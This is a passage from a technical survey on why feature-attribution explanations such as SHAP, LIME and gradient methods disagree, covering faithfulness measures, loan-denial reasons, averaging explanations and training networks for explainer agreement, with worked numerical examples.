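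A survey in *The Attribution Impossibility* gives an example of explanations that are accurate but unstable. It covers 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each from different seeds, and ranks each model's features by their average absolute SHAP value. The algorithm used computes SHAP exactly for decision trees, so each ranking was accurate for its own model in the sense that it contained no sampling error. Yet in 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10 per cent of comparisons.

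The proportion of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features rose from 35 per cent among those with fewer than 20 features to 93 per cent among larger ones. Part of this rise is expected, because larger datasets have many more pairs. A flip between two features that hardly matter would also count, though few users would care about it.

### Conflicts between measures of faithfulness

When no known answer is available, researchers estimate accuracy by changing the input and watching the output. But these estimates can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues demonstrate this with three common measures:

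- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in output when only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in output when the top-ranked features are removed. Higher is better.

In one example, a model has four on-off features and an output of 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The infidelity measure tests these single changes, while the other two measures use the two features with the highest scores.

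| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. P predicts every single change perfectly, but with only features 1 and 2 on, the output is 1, so P has the worst sufficiency of the three. Q scores better than R on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. All the values are exact, so these differences are not due to noise.

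The benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues contains a similar conflict. One of its tests adds small amounts of noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes. On the German Credit dataset, the plain gradient, gradient × input and SHAP all scored 0.026, but the correlations of their explanations with the model's coefficients were 1.00, 0.12 and 0.00, respectively. Someone who used only the noise test would have concluded that the three methods were equally faithful.

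Zhou and colleagues point out faults in other common tests. If a model's output is high whenever at least one of two features is present, removing one while the other remains changes nothing, so that feature would wrongly appear useless in a deletion test. Retraining the model without a feature can also mislead, because the new model may do equally well with a substitute, and a correct explanation of the original model would then fail the test.

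Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a list of scores is ambiguous, not because of errors in measuring a single quantity. The user therefore has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean before choosing a measure. This argument is convincing for measures such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it does not make every explanation defensible. As Zhou and colleagues note, LIME and SHAP define importance differently, but an explanation from either method would be wrong if it highlighted a feature that the model ignores.

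Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons a bank gives a refused loan applicant. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in log-odds of default among groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest shares.

The choice of reference profile can change which reason an explanation ranks first. Suppose a model lowers the log-odds of default by 0.03 for every \$1,000 of income and raises them by 0.5 for every late payment. Alice earns \$30,000 and has three late payments. Compared with someone who earns \$90,000 and has none, her income adds 1.8 to the log-odds and her late payments add 1.5, so income ranks first. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with \$35,000 and one late payment, her income adds 0.15 and her late payments add 1.0, so late payments rank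 first. Both explanations are exact, and each would be the same on every run.

Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. An example in the official interpretation of the law supports this choice, using the average scores of applicants at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile, with each feature at its 75th percentile.

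It is harder to settle how much credit each feature should get when features interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

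Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to treat interactions, so a bank that uses the Shapley rule has to justify it by the purpose of the notice.

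## Experiments that average explanations or train models for agreement

If agreement indicates accuracy, raising it might make explanations more accurate. Some researchers combine conflicting explanations into one, while others train the model so that its explanations conflict less.

### Averaging across methods

Scores from different methods need a common scale before averaging. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, combined five methods for explaining a model's predictions on photographs: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They kept only the positive scores, scaled each map so that its pixels added up to one, and took the mean. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead scaled each explanation to a Euclidean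 length of one. They considered the mean, the median and voting rules that combine rankings.

The choice of scale can change which feature ranks first in an averaged explanation. Suppose one method gives income 0.8 and debt 0.2, while another gives debt 0.5, age 0.2, tenure 0.2 and savings 0.1. Both lists add up to one, and their mean ranks income above debt, by 0.40 to 0.35. Scaling both lists to a Euclidean length of one reverses the order, with debt at 0.55 and income at 0.49, because this scaling gives more weight to the list whose scores are spread over more features.

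*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes differences in baseline, path and treatment of absent features, which rescaling cannot remove. For the earlier function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the slope is 0 and the contribution is 1. Their average, 0.5, is neither the slope nor the contribution.

Both papers prove that the mean explanation is at least as accurate as the individual methods are on average. Rieger and Hansen use the identity that links spread and error, and Bhatt and colleagues use the triangle inequality. Both proofs assume that there is one true explanation, and neither shows that the mean is as accurate as the best method. Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion that "we do better than when using one explanation function alone" therefore does not follow. If one method is exactly right and another is wrong, the mean of the two is less accurate than the first method.

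By the identity, the gain from averaging equals the spread between the methods. Averaging therefore helps most when the methods disagree and gives no gain when they agree. This means that a successful average is not evidence that agreement indicates accuracy.

### What averaging improved

Rieger and Hansen ran a deletion test on segments of photographs, in which an explanation scored higher if the network's output fell faster. On four of five networks, the mean of several methods' explanations scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than the best single method, on a scale where most methods scored between 70 and 87. On the fifth network, the mean tied with the best single method. The best single method differed between networks, so the mean is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method suits a network. But the test is imperfect, since LIME failed to beat an edge detector that used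 no information about the network.

A second version comes closer to treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. It divides each pixel's mean score by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so pixels on which the methods disagree count for less. This raised the score by at most another 0.5 points. However, this is a weak test of the idea, because Rieger and Hansen set the constant to ten times the average standard deviation. A pixel with average disagreement therefore lost only about 9 per cent of its score compared with a pixel on which all the methods agreed.

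On 90 photographs in which people had marked the important parts, the second version matched the marks better than any single method, although Rieger and Hansen write that the averages did not outperform the best single method. Either way, a match with human marks is evidence that an explanation is plausible.

Averaging also made explanations harder to manipulate, which is useful whether or not the average is more accurate. In these experiments, an attacker imperceptibly altered a photograph to make its explanation resemble one chosen in advance. The correlation with the chosen explanation rose by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for the average of three methods, even though the attacker knew about the averaging.

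Bhatt and colleagues measured different gains. They define complexity as the entropy of the absolute scores, which is lowest when one feature gets all the credit. Plain averaging can raise it, since the mean of $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ spreads the credit over two features. They therefore searched for a simpler combination of the explanations. On one image of a handwritten 4, this reduced complexity from 3.69 for the best single method to 3.21. A simpler explanation is easier to read, but it may omit features that the model uses.

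To make explanations less sensitive to small input changes, Bhatt and colleagues averaged over neighbouring inputs instead of methods. They explain an input by averaging the SHAP scores of similar training examples, with more weight on closer ones. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the average difference between explanations of nearby inputs from 0.16 to 0.07. But the average does not include the SHAP scores of the input itself, so if the model treated one applicant differently from similar applicants, that applicant's explanation would describe the others' cases. They report faithfulness only for the single methods, so their results do not show whether the smoother explanations are more accurate.

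### How similar methods outvote a different one

An average weights every method equally, including methods that make the same mistake. Suppose the correct attributions are 0.8 for income and 0.2 for debt. Three variants of LIME rank debt above income because they fill in absent features in the same misleading way, while a gradient method gives the correct attributions.

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Squared error |
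|---|---|---|---|
| Each LIME variant | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gradient method | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mean of all four | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Median of all four | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the gradient method and the averaged variants | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

As the proofs guarantee, the mean of all four methods has a smaller error than the methods' average error (0.375), but it still ranks debt first. The gradient method has no effect on the median. Giving the three variants the combined weight of one method restores the right order, but a user would have to know that the variants share an error. Equal weights reflect Rieger and Hansen's initial assumption that all the methods are equally good estimators.

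### Weights based on the model's responses

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, combine feature attributions using separate weights for each prediction. They query the model on randomly altered inputs and choose the weights that minimise the infidelity of the combined scores. They used 50 altered inputs to choose the weights and 200 new ones to test them.

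| Network | Infidelity of the best single method | Plain mean | Chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Lower values are better, so the plain mean was worse than the best single method on every network. Rieger and Hansen found the opposite, but with a different measure and different methods. The chosen weights did best everywhere. That gain comes from querying the model rather than from agreement, since the procedure can give all the weight to one method that the others contradict.

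Decker and colleagues also chose weights solely to keep explanations similar under small input changes. This tests more directly whether making explanations more stable also makes them more faithful. The result depended on which methods they combined. In one comparison, when the pool included Guided Backpropagation, the most stable combination for ResNet18 beat every individual method on all seven faithfulness scores. When the pool included Grad-CAM instead, the most stable combination had higher infidelity than the best individual method on four of the five networks.

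Even the favourable result needs caution, because Guided Backpropagation also did well on several of the same faithfulness scores, although its maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods could carry over into the combination, and recommend combining diverse methods.

### Newer methods and known answers

Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, tested several ways of combining explanations on six synthetic datasets. Each label depended on three or four features through a known formula, and the other features were noise. Their own method, WISCA, scales each explainer's scores to between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to explanations of confident predictions. They report that it consistently aligned with the most reliable individual method. This would help someone who doesn't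 know in advance which method is most reliable, but it does not imply that WISCA outperforms that method.

The scaling can misrepresent importance when scores are signed. In explanation A of the earlier loan example, debt has the lowest score, −0.30, so the formula would turn it into 0. Savings, at 0.02, would become 0.46. The main reason against the applicant would then look like the least important feature, unless the user took absolute values first.

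The known answers also describe the data rather than the trained models. One dataset sorts cases into classes by the value of

$$13F_{27}-F_{22}+F_{16}^2-1.5F_{12}$$

where every feature lies between 0 and 1. The first term varies far more than the others, so a model could classify roughly 93 per cent of cases correctly from $F_{27}$ alone. A faithful explanation of that model would name one feature, but the answer key expects four.

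*AGOP-IxG* (2026) evaluates a single gradient-based method, instead of a consensus, on synthetic data for which the correct feature scores are known. The data cover linear, nonlinear and interacting features. The new method gave the smallest share of credit to noise features on every synthetic benchmark. An explainer could get a perfect result on this measure by giving all the credit to any one useful feature, so the benchmark also compares rankings and top features. *AGOP-IxG* suggests using such benchmark scores to choose an explainer automatically, which would select methods by measured error instead of by agreement.

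### Voting across models

In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) combined explanations from many networks, rather than multiple explanations of a single network. One committee contained 81 networks trained on ImageNet, and another contained 85 trained to recognise birds. For each photograph, they applied the same explanation method, either LIME or SmoothGrad, to every network in the committee and averaged the rescaled results into a consensus. They then scored each network by how closely its explanation matched the consensus.

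The bird photographs came with human-drawn outlines of the birds. The consensus matched these outlines better than any single network's explanation did, and about 15 networks were enough for nearly the full benefit. Networks whose explanations were closer to the consensus also tended to classify more accurately. The correlation was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad on ImageNet, and 0.91 and 0.88 on the bird photographs.

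The relationship with accuracy may mainly reflect the difference between older, weaker designs and newer ones. Li and colleagues found no positive correlation among the 16 networks in the ResNet family. Accuracy here measures how often a network classifies correctly, not how faithful its explanations are.

An outline of the bird shows where it is, but may not show what a particular network used to recognise it. Suppose 5 of the 85 networks recognise seabirds from the water and the other 80 use the bird. Faithful explanations of those five would highlight the water, but the consensus would give the water only about 6 per cent of the credit, so the five networks would get low consensus scores because their explanations were faithful. An auditor looking for networks that rely on the background would learn more from the individual maps.

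The consensus may also match the outlines better because averaging 85 maps removes noise that the explainer introduces. Averaging 85 LIME runs on one network would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

Li and colleagues regard the consensus as an explanation of the data rather than of individual models. That interpretation fits their results, because the bird contains information that most accurate networks can use.

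In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) average explanations of a neural network, a random forest and a model that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours. If one model predicts the opposite class, they reverse the signs of its scores before averaging. If all three models refused Alice, for example, the average would mix the reasons of the bank's network with those of the other two. If the network refused her but the nearest-neighbour model approved her, the average would include the nearest-neighbour model's scores with their signs reversed. Vascotto and colleagues test how similar the averaged explanation stays when the input changes slightly, which does not show whether it is faithful to any of the three models.

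### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. They train a neural network to predict well and also to receive similar scores from two explainers, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The loss that training minimises is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\bigl[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr]$$

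where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction error, $s$ is Spearman's coefficient and $p$ is Pearson's correlation between the scores themselves. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides that weight between ranks and scores. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would penalise agreement.) Training requires derivatives, so Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two explainers and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation.

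With $\lambda=0.5$, the two explainers ranked 96 per cent of feature pairs in the same order on unseen California Housing data, up from 87 per cent with ordinary training. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in the loss. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, to 79 per cent.

The table shows the loss in predictive accuracy and one check of explanation quality. For that check, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones with no predictive value, then counted how often at least one of these appeared among an explainer's top five features.

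| Dataset | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: trained for agreement | Random feature in SHAP's top five: ordinary | Random feature in SHAP's top five: trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 8.7% | 20.4% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

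Accuracy fell slightly on two datasets, but on California Housing the network lost about half its advantage over a linear model. When the agreement term used only Pearson's correlation, with the same $\lambda$, the network's accuracy on California Housing was 80.3 per cent, below the linear model's.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude from the random features that training for agreement did not corrupt the explanations. The results support this overall, since random features reached the top five less often after this training in 12 of the 18 comparisons across three datasets and six explainers. But on California Housing, they reached it more often for five of the six explainers, and SHAP's rate more than doubled. The check also can't show whether an explainer that keeps random features out of its top five puts the real ones in the right order.

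### Simpler models or merely matching explanations

Some evidence suggests that the networks themselves became easier to explain. As $\lambda$ increased, their outputs came closer to those of a linear model, where the average gradient along a path equals the plain gradient. SmoothGrad and LIME also agreed more, which suggests a change in the networks because training did not reward agreement between those two methods.

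But greater linearity cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained networks with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the networks also became more linear by the same measure, but agreement hardly improved.

A network can also satisfy the agreement term while both explainers miss something important. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\max(0,\;x_2-x_1-0.1)$$

at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The second term is zero along the whole path between them, so the plain gradient and the average gradient are both $(1,0)$. Agreement is perfect, and $x_2$ appears not to matter. Yet raising $x_2$ by 0.2 doubles the output from 1 to 2. Training on agreement at this input would give the network no reason to change.

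Agreement produced by training models for it is weaker evidence that an explanation is right than agreement that arises without such training. Suppose one method is right half the time, and a second agrees with 90 per cent of its right explanations and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Agreement raises the probability that an explanation is right from 50 to 75 per cent. If training raises those rates of agreement to 98 and 90 per cent, agreement raises the probability only to 52 per cent.

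Training could still make explanations more accurate by simplifying the model. If the first method became right 80 per cent of the time, a user would have good reason to trust it more, but agreement would add only about one percentage point. Researchers could test whether training has this effect by training networks that must use a planted feature, with and without the agreement term, and comparing how often explainers find it.

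Schwarzschild and colleagues say that better consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable, but makes the choice of explainer matter less. This would benefit applicants, because the reasons they are given would depend less on which software the bank uses. A bank could also use the method to pass an audit that checks only whether explainers agree.
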